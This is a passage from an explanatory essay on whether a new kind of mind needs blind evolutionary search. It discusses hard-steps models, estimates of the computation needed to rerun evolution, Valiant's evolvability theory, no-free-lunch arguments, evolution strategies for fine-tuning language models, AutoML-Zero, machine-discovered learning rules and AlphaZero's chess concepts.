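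Mills and colleagues also question whether a step that seems to have happened only once must have been unlikely. The first lineage to take it may have crowded out later ones, or others may have taken it and died out. Plants and most algae owe their photosynthesis to a single capture of a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long treated this capture as unique, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had captured another bacterium only about 100 million years ago. *Paulinella* has just three known species, and if it had died out in the distant past, nobody would know about the second capture. Human-like intelligence may likewise have evolved more than once among our extinct relatives.

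They don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, on Overcoming Bias, that any one of the changes might have had to wait until conditions on Earth allowed it, but that this leaves two patterns unexplained. The big changes are spread fairly evenly over Earth's history, and the typical gap between them is about as long as the time Earth has left to support life. The hard-steps model predicts both patterns, but without hard steps the second looks like a remarkable coincidence.

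Watson (2025) combines the two explanations in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, treating a hard step as the start of a planetary change that takes hundreds of millions of years. Photosynthesis, for example, was releasing oxygen long before much of it built up in the air. With such delays included, the model's estimate is just two or three hard steps. Telescopes may help decide between the accounts. Mills and colleagues expect oxygen-rich atmospheres to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough, while Watson thinks searches probably won't find one.

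The average gap of 0.9 billion years describes only planets where every step succeeded, so it doesn't predict when the next step will come. A hard further step with an expected wait of 100 billion years would have about a 1 percent chance of happening in Earth's last billion habitable years. If Mills and colleagues are right, a further step could come fairly soon after conditions allow it. But their account explains only the timing of known steps, so we can't use it to tell whether there is another one or what conditions it would need.

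Hanson expects the next great change, life spreading visibly through space, to come in much less than a million years, which is too soon for a hard step. But that change would depend more on technology than on new genes.

### The cost of repeating evolution

Powerful enough computers could run an artificial evolution much faster than nature did. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation this would take by counting the neurons a simulation would have to include. They left out the billions of years before nervous systems existed. The calculation below uses their simple model of a neuron.

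| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Insects alive at one time | 10¹⁹ |
| Neurons in each, using the fruit fly's number | 10⁵ |
| Neurons in all insects | 10²⁴ |
| Neurons in all animals, allowing ten times as many | 10²⁵ |
| Operations per second to simulate one neuron | 10³ |
| Operations per second for all of them | 10²⁸ |
| Seconds in a billion years | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| Total operations | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |

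To finish within a year, a computer would have to perform about 10³⁷ operations per second. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, depending mainly on how detailed each simulated neuron must be, but the factors they list imply that the range should start at about 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 performed 10¹⁶ operations per second. Shulman and Bostrom thought another century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap.

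The researcher Ajeya Cotra used a similar figure in a 2020 forecast of when AI would transform the world. The forecast compared the computation needed with several biological benchmarks, called anchors. The evolution anchor was the highest, at about 10⁴¹ operations. This is lower than the table's total mainly because Cotra assumed that all the nervous systems alive at one time perform about 10²⁵ operations per second, a thousandth of the figure above.

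By comparison, Kaplan's figure for most 2026 Claude models was under 10²⁶ operations. Cotra's figure is 10¹⁵ times as large, and the total in the table is about 3 × 10¹⁸ times as large.

A search for a further step could start from something more advanced than worms, so the best precedent for the computation it would need may be the step from ape to human. Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before farming at fewer than 10⁷ people, each with fewer than 10¹¹ neurons. If our ancestors were never more numerous over the past six million years, simulating all their brains with the same simple neurons would take at most about 2 × 10³⁵ operations. That upper limit is still two billion times as many as a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

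These figures leave out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings. They also hold only if evolution would produce intelligence again on the first attempt. If it succeeds on only one planet in a thousand, the expected amount of computation is a thousand times higher, and if it succeeds on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, no computer could ever repeat it. The observation selection effect makes these odds uncertain, so the amount of computation needed is uncertain too.

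On the other hand, evolution was a very inefficient way to produce intelligence. It didn't select for intelligence in particular, and much of the selection drove other changes, such as the continuing coevolution of parasites and immune systems. Mutations that have always been fatal also keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could avoid much of this waste, but they can't say whether doing so would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A reduction of 15 would bring Cotra's figure down to the size of a training run in 2026.

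But the gains in efficiency would come from guidance. Engineers would select for reasoning directly, arrange tests in order of difficulty and learn which kinds of mutation usually fail. An evolutionary search becomes practical as people make it less blind, which counts against the view that only blind search can succeed.

*The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (Hannun, 2021) describes the same trade-off. Every assumption that designers build in saves computation but may exclude the minds they are looking for. Hannun suggests a compromise in which designers supply the first versions of inheritance, mutation and selection, then let these evolve too. The first large many-celled organisms might be a good model for the starting point, because they were still fairly simple but appeared after most of the time it took human intelligence to evolve had passed.

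Hannun argues that AI researchers should put more effort into evolutionary methods because most of the computation behind human intelligence took place during evolution. Hannun notes that evolution lasted about 10⁹ times as long as the few years in which a child learns, but doesn't estimate the computation involved and concedes that the two processes may differ in efficiency. A ratio of durations can't show how much computation either process used, or how researchers should divide their effort.

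### Has selection stopped?

Miles argues in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* that nature can't take a further step in intelligence without computers. Clever animals are better at cheating one another, so their groups stay small. Chimpanzees and bonobos, for example, rarely live in groups of more than a hundred. Once our ancestors had language and shared ideas, they could cooperate in their thousands. From then on, Miles argues, culture shaped human groups and natural selection had nothing left to act on, so people stopped getting cleverer. The same would happen to any other species that reached this point, so natural minds anywhere in the universe would average an IQ of around 100.

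The argument depends on a mistake about natural selection. Selection continues as long as people differ in inherited traits that affect how many children they have, whether for biological or cultural reasons. Culture can also create new selection pressures. For instance, after people began to keep dairy animals, selection favoured adults who could digest milk.

Genetic studies also suggest that selection can still act on traits linked to intelligence after culture takes over, though not always in the direction of higher intelligence. In 2017 Augustine Kong and colleagues reported that Icelanders with more of the gene variants associated with long schooling had slightly fewer children, so these variants became a little rarer among people born between 1910 and 1990. In 2024 Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues reported that ancient DNA from western Eurasia shows signs of selection for variants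 that now predict more schooling and higher test scores. Both results should be read cautiously, because the variants predict success in modern societies and nobody knows what effect they had on the minds of early farmers.

Miles also relies on Maynard Smith's classification of language as a major transition. Mills and colleagues point out that many biologists have since dropped language from the list, because they now reserve the term for when separate organisms combine into a new kind of individual. Miles calls human intelligence a one-in-a-billion event because only one of more than a billion species has it. That count is weak evidence of how hard human intelligence was to evolve, since the first species to evolve it may have prevented others from doing so.

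A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. In modern societies, people with slightly better minds don't reliably have more children, so there may be no steady selection pressure towards a higher kind of mind. Biological evolution would then be unlikely to produce one, even without barriers like those in Lem's novel. Defenders of blind search would have to rely on artificial evolution instead.

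### An upper bound for designers

Evolution's success also supports an argument that intelligence can be reached on purpose. If a process without foresight could make a human mind, designers with foresight should be able to make one too. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers made a similar argument. On this view, designing a mind can be no harder than evolving one, because designers could at worst repeat what evolution did.

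Shulman and Bostrom point out two weak assumptions in the argument. The first is that human intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve, which we cannot infer from the fact that it evolved. The second is that designers can do at least as well as evolution, which needs separate evidence. The bound is therefore only as low as the effort needed to repeat evolution, including on all the planets where it failed. Even so, the human brain proves that a physical system can think as people do, and designers can study the brain.

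Neural networks match people at many tasks, and training them takes a tiny fraction of the computation in these estimates, so the bound is also loose for those tasks. Learning from human text gave the networks a large advantage, but designers are free to use whatever evolution has already produced.

The bound doesn't apply to a step above the human level, because no process is known to have taken one. Such a step might be easy, might have an expected wait of 10¹⁰⁰ years, or might be impossible. The same gap in the evidence affects blind search, because past steps put no limit on how hard the next one could be. The absence of a higher kind of mind on Earth is almost no evidence either way, since modern humans have existed for only about 200,000 years, less than 0.01% of the time evolution took to produce them.

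## What mathematics says about evolution and learning

Mathematicians can compare how long evolution and other kinds of search would take to solve the same problem, a comparison we can't make from the history of life alone. Their models leave out most of biology, but mathematicians can use them to test the claim that *only* blind search could succeed.

### Evolution as a learner

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant, in *Evolvability* (2009), treated evolution as a kind of learning. Imagine an organism that faces *n* conditions, each either present or absent, and must either respond or do nothing. For every combination of conditions, one of the two choices is better. The rule that always makes the better choice is the target, *f*, and the organism follows a rule of its own, *r*. Its performance is

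Perf(r) = Σ f(x) · r(x) · D(x)

where the sum runs over every combination of conditions *x*, and D(x) is how often that combination occurs. Both rules have the value +1 for responding and −1 for doing nothing. An organism that is always right scores 1, and one that is right half the time scores 0.

In each generation, a limited number of mutants compete. If any do noticeably better than the parent, one of those replaces it. Otherwise, a mutant that does about as well may replace it. Selection depends only on each mutant's overall score, not on which combinations it got wrong. Valiant calls a class of targets evolvable if evolution can get close to any target in the class from any starting point, with a population size and numbers of generations and experiences that grow only polynomially with *n*.

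Some useful rules are evolvable when all combinations are equally common. Suppose the best rule is to respond only when conditions 1, 2 and 3 are all present, and the organism starts by always responding, which is wrong seven times out of eight. Mutations can add a condition to its rule, drop one or swap one for another. Adding condition 4, which is irrelevant, cuts the errors to one half, because the organism now responds less often. Once the rule includes the three right conditions, dropping the fourth improves it again. Evolution thus reaches the target by way of a feature that the target lacks. (Polynomial growth does not always mean small numbers. For ten conditions and 5 percent errors, Valiant's proof allows each mutant on the order of a trillion experiences.)

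Anything evolvable in this sense is also efficiently learnable, because a learner who sees the same experiences, along with the better choice in each, can calculate every mutant's score and imitate evolution step by step. As *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) explains, Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that a learner restricted to correlational statistical queries can learn exactly the evolvable classes. In such a query, the learner proposes a function φ with values between −1 and 1 and receives the average of φ(x) · f(x), to within a small error, without seeing any individual examples.

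If φ is an organism's rule, this average is its performance, so a learner with these queries can do whatever evolution can. More surprisingly, evolution can also do whatever such a learner can. Roughly, a mutation can add a little of φ to an organism's behaviour. If φ matches the target well, the mutant does better and spreads, and its genes then record the answer to the query.

This is a generous model of evolution, because it allows a mutation to be the output of any efficient computation on the parent's genes. Real mutations are probably much less sophisticated. In *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, Feldman (2010) later found a large class of evolution algorithms that are monotone, meaning performance never has to fall along the way, and concluded that evolvability was more versatile than there had been reason to suspect.

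### The hidden switches

Even so, some patterns are easy to learn but impossible to evolve efficiently. One is the rule for the lamp described earlier, which lights when an odd number of the switches that matter are on. Suppose there are four switches. Let *a*₁ be 1 if the first switch matters and 0 if it doesn't, and likewise for the others. Each observation then gives an equation for whether a sum of these values is odd (1) or even (0), so 1 + 1 = 0.

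| Switches that are on | Lamp | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | On | *a*₁ + *a*₂ = 1 |
| 2 and 3 | On | *a*₂ + *a*₃ = 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Off | *a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ = 0 |
| 3 and 4 | Off | *a*₃ + *a*₄ = 0 |

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives *a*₃ = 1. The second then gives *a*₂ = 0, the first gives *a*₁ = 1 and the fourth gives *a*₄ = 1, so switches 1, 3 and 4 matter. The same method works with 100 switches, and a computer can solve the equations almost instantly.

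In Valiant's model, evolution can use only each mutant's score. Suppose the correct set is switches 1, 3 and 4, and a mutant uses only switches 1 and 3. Its predictions are correct whenever switch 4 is off and wrong whenever it is on, so it scores exactly half, as does every other wrong set. The fitness landscape is therefore flat except for a single spike at the correct set, and a mutant that is nearly right scores no better than any other wrong one.

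Michael Kearns had already proved that following some other kind of rule would not help a mutant enough. The squares of any rule's correlations with all the possible lamps add up to 1, so a rule can have a correlation of 1/1,000 or more with at most a million lamps. With 100 switches there are about 10³⁰ possible lamps, so evolution would need on the order of 10²⁴ tests to check them all, even if it could reliably detect a correlation that small.

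So in this model, a learner can efficiently reach every target that this kind of evolution can, and more. This is a mathematical version of the reply in the LessWrong exchange that intelligence can use evolution wherever it helps.

However, the learner can lose this advantage when the lamp is unreliable. If it gives the wrong result one time in ten, the equations contradict one another, and some cryptographic schemes rely on the assumption that nobody can then find the switches efficiently. Valiant also accepts that this kind of pattern may look biologically unnatural, and points out that the theory predicts this, since evolution could not depend on patterns it cannot find. The example does not show that a higher kind of mind would be such a pattern.

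### Targets that change

Valiant's model has a fixed target, at least within each phase of evolution. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* shows that Feldman's equivalence still holds when the target changes slowly. But new targets also arise in nature, and the organisms that met earlier ones become the starting point for the next. Valiant suggests that biological evolution consists of many such phases. Simple rules evolve first, and later rules use their outputs as new conditions. Complexity can grow without limit in this process as long as each layer of rules is useful on its own.

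A well-chosen series of targets can make even the lamp evolvable. Suppose 50 of the 100 switches matter, and the environment first rewards predicting a lamp that depends on only one of them, then one that depends on that switch and a second, and so on. Each phase requires finding a single switch, so the whole series takes at most 100 + 99 + ... + 51 = 3,775 tests. Without the intermediate targets, the number of tests is astronomical.

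The theorems do not explain where such a series of targets would come from, so they provide very little insight into open-ended change. Valiant attributes the series to the "serendipitous combination" of the environment and earlier results. The theorems also concern efficiency, since with unlimited time even trying every possible set of switches would succeed. POET's evolving obstacle courses show that engineered systems can generate some useful targets. A defender of blind search could still claim that only nature can supply the right series for a new kind of mind, which is possible but would be a claim about targets.

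### No free lunch

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that no search method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. This result, known as the no-free-lunch theorem, applies to methods that never test the same design twice.

Suppose four designs, A, B, C and D, stand in a row, and each scores either 0 or 1. There are 16 possible sets of scores, or landscapes. Two searchers both test B and C first and find that B scores 0 and C scores 1, which leaves four possible landscapes. One searcher, a climber, continues in the direction of improvement and tests D next, while the other, a contrarian, turns back and tests A.

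| Scores of A, B, C, D | Climber finds | Contrarian finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each searcher succeeds in two of the four landscapes. The same is true for any other results from B and C, because past tests give no information about untested designs when every landscape is equally likely. Suppose instead that scores never alternate all the way along the row, which rules out the third landscape. Even this small amount of structure makes following the slope the better strategy, since the climber succeeds in two of the remaining three landscapes and the contrarian in only one.

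The no-free-lunch theorem supports the argument for blind search only if the space of possible minds has no structure that a searcher could use. But in such a space, natural selection would also do no better than trying genomes in order. Valiant points out that random search would have taken exponential time, much too long to produce the complex structures of living things. Evolution's success is good evidence that the space has some structure, at least in the parts that evolution has explored. A defender of blind search therefore can't rely on both that success and the theorem. They could make the weaker claim that the structure exists but only selection can use it, but the theorem doesn't support that claim.

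The theorem also comes up in disputes about superintelligence. In an essay on The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that superintelligence can be defined but not built. He compares it to an organism that is hardier than a tardigrade, hunts better than a pack of orcas and multiplies faster than bacteria, which he thinks could not exist. He thinks no mind could excel at every problem either, because adapting it to some problems makes it worse at others. Hoel admits that the theorem averages over all possibilities, however unlikely, so he relies on a broader "No Free Lunch principle" instead.

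A reader replied that humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems despite the theorem. The reader argued that trade-offs must begin somewhere, but nothing shows that they begin at the human level, just as the speed of light does not prevent machines from being very fast by human standards. This seems right. Hoel's principle is a reasonable objection to the idea of a mind that is best at everything, but a qualitative step requires only some new abilities and may involve losing others.

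### A random step in a million dimensions

If the space of minds does have slopes, a searcher who can measure them has a large advantage over one who takes random steps. A design with *d* adjustable numbers, such as the parameters of a neural network, can be treated as a point in a space of *d* dimensions. The gradient points in the direction that raises performance fastest. A random step is useful to the extent that it points the same way. The cosine of the angle between the step and the gradient measures this, and it is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

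Suppose a random step changes each number independently, by an amount drawn from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its component along the gradient follows the same bell curve, so the average size of that component is √(2/π), or about 0.8. The total length of the step is about √*d*, because all *d* changes contribute to it. The average absolute cosine is therefore about

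√(2/(π*d*))

With a million parameters, a random step climbs a steady slope on average only 0.0008 times as far as a step of the same length along the gradient, even if the searcher tests each step and reverses those that point downhill. Matching one gradient step therefore takes about 1,250 random steps. With seven billion parameters, it takes about 100,000. Calculating the whole gradient of a neural network takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once.

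### Evolving language models

This makes some recent results surprising. Developers usually tune a language model for particular tasks after it has learned to predict text. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, did this without calculating gradients, in models with up to eight billion parameters. They made 30 copies of a model, added small random changes to every parameter of each copy and scored the copies on a task. They then updated the original by

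Δθ = (α/N) · Σ Zᵢ εᵢ

where εᵢ is the random change to copy *i*, N is the number of copies and α sets the size of the update. Zᵢ is positive if the copy scored above the average of the group and negative if it scored below. The original moves towards the changes that did relatively well and away from those that did badly. Earlier experiments with such evolution strategies had used 10,000 copies or more for much smaller networks.

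The task was to combine given numbers into a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. The evolution strategy improved a seven-billion-parameter model from 31.2 to 66.8 percent, while the best standard reinforcement learning method reached 55.1 percent. The comparison may have been unfair to reinforcement learning. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran the task with a smaller model that Qiu and colleagues had also used. They got 56.4 percent with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that had reached only 14.8 percent in the earlier study. In their tests, GRPO beat the evolution strategy in seven of eight comparisons, usually by a few points. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, used another model and found that the evolution strategy did better on all four tasks, by 1.5 to 5.2 points.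 The two methods seem roughly equal on such tasks, which still needs explaining.

Part of the explanation is that most of the random movement does no harm. Hoy and colleagues found that the evolution strategy moved a model's parameters about 90 to 100 times as far as GRPO did, mostly in directions that made no difference to the task. Models halfway between the two results also worked well. Liang, Song and colleagues propose in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) that performance depends on a small number of directions, and that this number does not grow in proportion to the model's size. If so, many different random changes share some useful component, and the cosine is misleading because a step can be almost entirely irrelevant to the task without making the model worse.

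Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that partway through training, nearly all the randomly changed copies were worse than the original, often all 30, yet the original kept improving. They explain this by treating the landscape as a slope that curves downwards. All the random changes have almost the same length, so the curvature lowers every copy's score by about the same amount. The copies' scores differ because some changes happen to point further uphill than others. If the original scores 80 and the copies score between 60 and 64, the original can still improve by moving in the direction of the copies that scored 64.

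The original then takes a much shorter step than the copies did, about 9 percent as long with the settings that Dailey and colleagues used. The harm from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so the original suffers less than 1 percent of the harm that a copy does. Averaging over N copies leaves the useful part of the step unchanged and divides the irrelevant part by √N. With 30 copies and seven billion parameters, the step still contains about 15,000 units of irrelevant movement for each useful unit, which is good enough if most directions are flat.

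These results are weaker evidence for blind search than the name "evolution strategies" suggests. The changes to the copies are blind, but the method largely uses them to estimate a gradient, combining information from all the copies, including the failures. Selection that kept only copies better than the original would often have kept none. Dailey and colleagues also tried moving only in the direction of the best copy, which worked less well than using the average of all the copies. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) proved that, for a broad class of problems, the update approaches the gradient as the number of parameters grows, provided the random changes are small enough.

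It also starts from a model that gradients have already trained. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested an even simpler method, which tries up to 5,000 random changes to a trained model, keeps the best 50 or so resulting models and combines their answers by vote. For large models, this was competitive with standard methods. Near small or untrained models, good solutions are so rare that a search needs something like gradients to find them. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that random changes produced lasting improvements on a set of mathematics problems in 12 of 18 models. The paper suggests that random changes succeed where the region of good solutions is wide.

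Some of these gains may have little to do with finding better models. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, added a random bias to a model's output instead of changing its parameters. On most reasoning tasks this did at least as well as changing all the parameters, so much of the benefit probably comes from producing varied answers, selecting among them and voting. Gan and Isola acknowledge that part of the improvement in their tests came from better formatting.

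Training from scratch takes far more copies. Sarkar and colleagues trained a language model this way with an evolution strategy, using up to 1,048,576 copies per update, and found that large populations were necessary. Their model predicted text slightly better than one trained with gradients, but the two had different designs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. The experiment does show that blind tests can replace calculated gradients given enough computing power.

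The irrelevant movement can also weaken a model's general knowledge. When Hoy and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in turn, its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 77.5 to 73.8 percent with the evolution strategy, but rose slightly with GRPO. *Hyper-ES* (2026) describes a proposed remedy that adds more guidance. The method first finds a few directions in which performance improves, then searches at random only among combinations of those.

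### Valleys and long climbs

All these methods need some slope to follow. In 2014 Krishnendu Chatterjee and colleagues calculated how long a population takes to find a genetic sequence with a new function when much of the landscape is flat. On many landscapes, this time grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, even if there are many suitable sequences and each has a broad slope around it. There are about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of 100 genetic letters, so a population could drift across a flat region almost indefinitely.

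They also found that the search time grows only polynomially if some process keeps producing fresh starting points a few changes away from the target. Gene duplication could do this, because an organism can go on using one copy of a gene while the other changes. About 4.4 million sequences differ from a given 100-letter sequence in exactly three places, which a large population can feasibly try. This process doesn't need foresight, but engineers can use the same method by saving a promising design and restarting from it, as Go-Explore did.

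A landscape can also be difficult without having any valleys. In 2019 Artem Kaznatcheev described landscapes with a single peak and a short uphill path to it from every point, on which natural selection can still take an exponential number of steps. The population follows a very long route because it always moves to the fittest mutant. A searcher who could see the short path would reach the peak much sooner. Kaznatcheev also showed that on other landscapes no efficient procedure can find even a local peak, assuming a standard conjecture in the theory of computation. That limit applies to engineers as much as to evolution. It also means that a population may go on improving for as long as it exists without ever reaching a peak.

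### Evolution that learns

Evolution may also become less blind over time. In *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?*, the computer scientist Richard Watson argues that past selection changes which variations are likely to occur in future. Suppose a four-legged animal would benefit from being taller. If each leg varies independently, a mutation will usually lengthen only one, which may leave the animal worse off. If past evolution has linked the legs' development, a single mutation, though still random, can lengthen all four together.

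Watson's evidence comes from computer models of how genes regulate one another. Natural selection changes the connections between genes in whatever direction increases fitness, much as training changes the connections in a neural network. Watson argues that this gives gene networks the same ability to learn. Evolution can then become better at solving new problems without looking ahead. Valiant's limits still apply, because his model already allows mutations to depend on the parent's genes in any way that can be computed efficiently.

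If Watson is right, the variations that led to the human mind were not purely blind, since they carried some information about what had worked before. That weakens the claim that only blind variation could produce a new kind of mind, because the one known example had some guidance. But such guidance, like Schmidhuber's library of old solutions, helps only when new problems resemble old ones. A very different kind of mind might depend on variations that past selection had made rare, in which case the guidance could hinder the search.

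## Engineered systems that search for new methods of thinking

Evolution can vary only existing organisms, and each intermediate form has to survive. Engineers can start from any design and keep a promising one running for as long as they like, even if it performs poorly. Some have built systems that search for new ways of learning or reasoning, and these systems provide the most direct evidence on whether people can deliberately search for a new kind of mind.

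### Programs that evolution never tried

In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2015) argued that evolution has explored only "a tiny and special subset" of all possible programs. Natural selection kept mental programs that fit in a small brain and helped animals reproduce. Tooby expected engineers to find other programs, based on different principles, that could detect relationships no animal has perceived.

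The subset is certainly tiny. Peter Crockford and colleagues estimated in 2023 that at most about 10⁴⁰ cells have ever lived. If each had tested a different 200-bit program, they would have covered less than one part in 10²⁰ of the programs of that length. But nearly all those programs do nothing useful, so the size of the unexplored space doesn't show that it contains better minds, or that anyone could find them.

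According to Tooby's "iron law", a program that makes a mind clever about one thing makes it stupid about others. If so, intelligence can grow only by combining many specialised programs, and there is no master algorithm to discover. The law resembles Hoel's principle and has the same weakness, because nothing shows that the trade-offs begin at the human level. A single language model now writes software, translates and proves theorems. Training may have produced many specialised programs inside it, but nobody had to design each one.

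According to Gardels, in *AI May Be Smarter Than We Think*, the philosopher Jacob Browning holds that trial and error without forethought drives most progress, in AI as in nature. But Browning also thinks that evolution is limited because it can build only on solutions it has already found, whereas machines could leap to "strange new regions". On this view, natural selection is only one form of trial and error, though the argument for blind search treats them as the same thing.

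### Searching for the whole learner

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) wrote that most researchers try to invent the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and assume that somebody will eventually combine dozens or hundreds of them into a working mind. He proposed an AI-generating algorithm that would instead search automatically for the structure of the learner, the rule by which it learns, and the environments in which it learns.

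Clune gave two reasons to expect this to work. First, computer vision improved as machines learned more of the system. Researchers began by programming everything by hand, then designed visual features and let machines learn how to use them. From about 2012 they let machines learn the whole system, which worked best. Second, evolution, an unintelligent process, has already produced general intelligence. Clune accepted that the search could use methods that follow gradients instead of evolutionary ones.

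Clune accepted much of premise 2. People can't just score candidates for intelligence, because similar candidates would usually get the same score, and the differences that did appear would sometimes be misleading. Giving bacteria IQ tests, for example, would not help anyone breed intelligent bacteria. Clune preferred to generate challenges just beyond what the current learners can do, as POET does with obstacle courses. This would remove the need to describe the final mind, but someone would still have to decide what makes a challenge worthwhile, which Clune called one of the key open questions.

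*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) defines open-endedness relative to an observer. Let L(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected error in predicting a system's *T*th product after seeing the first *t*. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

- Novelty: for any *t* and any later *T*, there is a still later product *T*′ for which L(*t*, *T*′) > L(*t*, *T*).
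- Learnability: seeing more products always helps, so L(*t*′, *T*) < L(*t*, *T*) whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*.

A television showing random static fails the first condition, because a viewer soon learns all there is to learn about it. If somebody keeps switching it to unrelated kinds of static, it fails the second, because past channels don't help the viewer predict the next one. The same reasoning rules out the search that keeps printing new random digits. A model trained on a fixed collection of text also fails, because an observer who had learned everything in the collection would no longer be surprised.

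Hughes and colleagues argue that a superhuman intelligence must be open-ended, since it has to make discoveries that no human could match. They conclude that training on ever more text won't be enough, and that a system will have to form hypotheses and test them. Their first claim is nearly true by definition, but it only describes what the finished mind would do. A search with a fixed objective could still produce a mind that makes endless discoveries.

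The definition also has trouble with a qualitative step up in intelligence. A mouse could find a series of aircraft designs novel but could never learn from them, so the series would not be open-ended for the mouse. By the same reasoning, a higher mind's products would not be open-ended for people if people could never learn from them. Hughes and colleagues accept this and add that people could not safely guide such a system.

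The systems that Hughes and colleagues describe all have limits. An agent called AdA trained on tasks drawn from 25 billion variants, but its new abilities began to level off after about a month. AlphaGo kept finding new strategies, but only for Go. Hughes and colleagues suggest that language models could help by proposing changes and judging which results are interesting, because they have learned what people find interesting. That would make the search much less blind, but perhaps also less likely to find methods unlike those people already know.

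### Learning rules found by machine

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes an early experiment at Google that searched for whole learning algorithms, with almost no guidance in proposing candidates. Each candidate was a short program with three parts, which prepared the memory, made a prediction and learned from the right answer. The programs could use 65 operations that people typically learn by high school, such as multiplying numbers or taking a sine. The researchers left out derivatives and all concepts from machine learning, leaving the search to find them.

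The search used blind variation with selection, starting from empty programs. It repeatedly picked about ten programs at random, copied the one that predicted best, usually made a random change to the copy, and dropped the oldest program in the population. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, only one random program in ten million matched a standard method. Evolution found such programs about five times as efficiently as random sampling, and its advantage grew on harder tasks until random sampling found nothing.

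In one experiment, the programs had to imitate small neural networks with random settings. When the search used a single network, it evolved a program with that network's settings written into it. With 100 different networks, this no longer worked, and evolution rediscovered backpropagation, the standard way of calculating a neural network's gradient. Real and colleagues had made the search easier by allowing only the operations such networks need and fixing the length of each part of the program.

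They then allowed many more operations and used about 10,000 computer processes. The task was to tell two categories of picture apart. The best evolved algorithm beat two simple methods designed by people.

| Pictures | Linear method | Simple neural network | Evolved algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 77.7% | 82.2% | 84.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 59.6% | 85.1% | 88.1% |
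| ImageNet, reduced in size | 76.4% | 78.4% | 80.8% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothes) | 97.9% | 98.2% | 98.6% |

This algorithm added noise to its inputs, rescaled its gradients and combined its settings from different stages of training. People already knew versions of all three techniques. It is impressive that blind search found them without having them built in, but that is no evidence of a new kind of thinking. The search was designed to avoid human bias, but its building blocks still limited what it could find. Real and colleagues point out that their programs could not contain loops and handled one example at a time, which ruled out many modern methods.

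A later project replaced random changes with gradients. In reinforcement learning, an agent usually learns to predict something useful, such as how much reward an action will bring, and adjusts according to a rule written by people. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) asked in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* whether a machine could find alternatives to such basic concepts. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe a much larger attempt in *disco rl*, the project page for a paper in *Nature*.

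The researchers made the learning rule a neural network that began with random settings. Many agents used it to learn, each in its own game. The system then calculated which small change to the rule would have made the agents learn better, made that change and repeated the process. Each agent also made extra predictions that nobody had assigned a meaning. By the end, these predictions carried information about upcoming large rewards and about how undecided the agent would be in its later choices.

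The rule discovered on 57 Atari games also worked in very different games. Adding harder environments to the search, for a total of 103, improved the rule. On several benchmarks it matched or beat the best human-designed rules. This comes closer to a new method of learning than AutoML-Zero did, because people specified neither the rule nor the meaning of the extra predictions. But the agents still learned by acting and collecting rewards, and the games' designers decided what earned a reward. Apart from its random start, the search for the rule was not blind.

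### Chess ideas that people could learn

A system can also find new ideas without changing how it learns. DeepMind's AlphaZero was given the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. Training brought its neural network's predictions closer to the results of a longer search, so it followed gradients towards better play. It became far stronger than any human, which raised the question of whether it used ideas that people lacked.

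In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for concepts. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, and looked for directions that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero chose from those it rejected. They kept a concept only if it helped another network choose AlphaZero's moves in unfamiliar positions, and if AlphaZero's games accounted for it better than strong human players' games did.

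Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve chess puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles. The study had only four players and no control group, so practice may explain some of the improvement, but the result suggests that people can learn at least some of what a machine has discovered.

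People could learn AlphaZero's chess concepts, so these count as discoveries rather than signs of a new kind of mind. But the study discarded concepts that were hard to teach, so it could hardly have found any that people couldn't learn. AlphaZero may have others that no human could use. Chess also gives a search an unusually clear test of success, because the rules determine who has won.

### Letting a language model propose the changes

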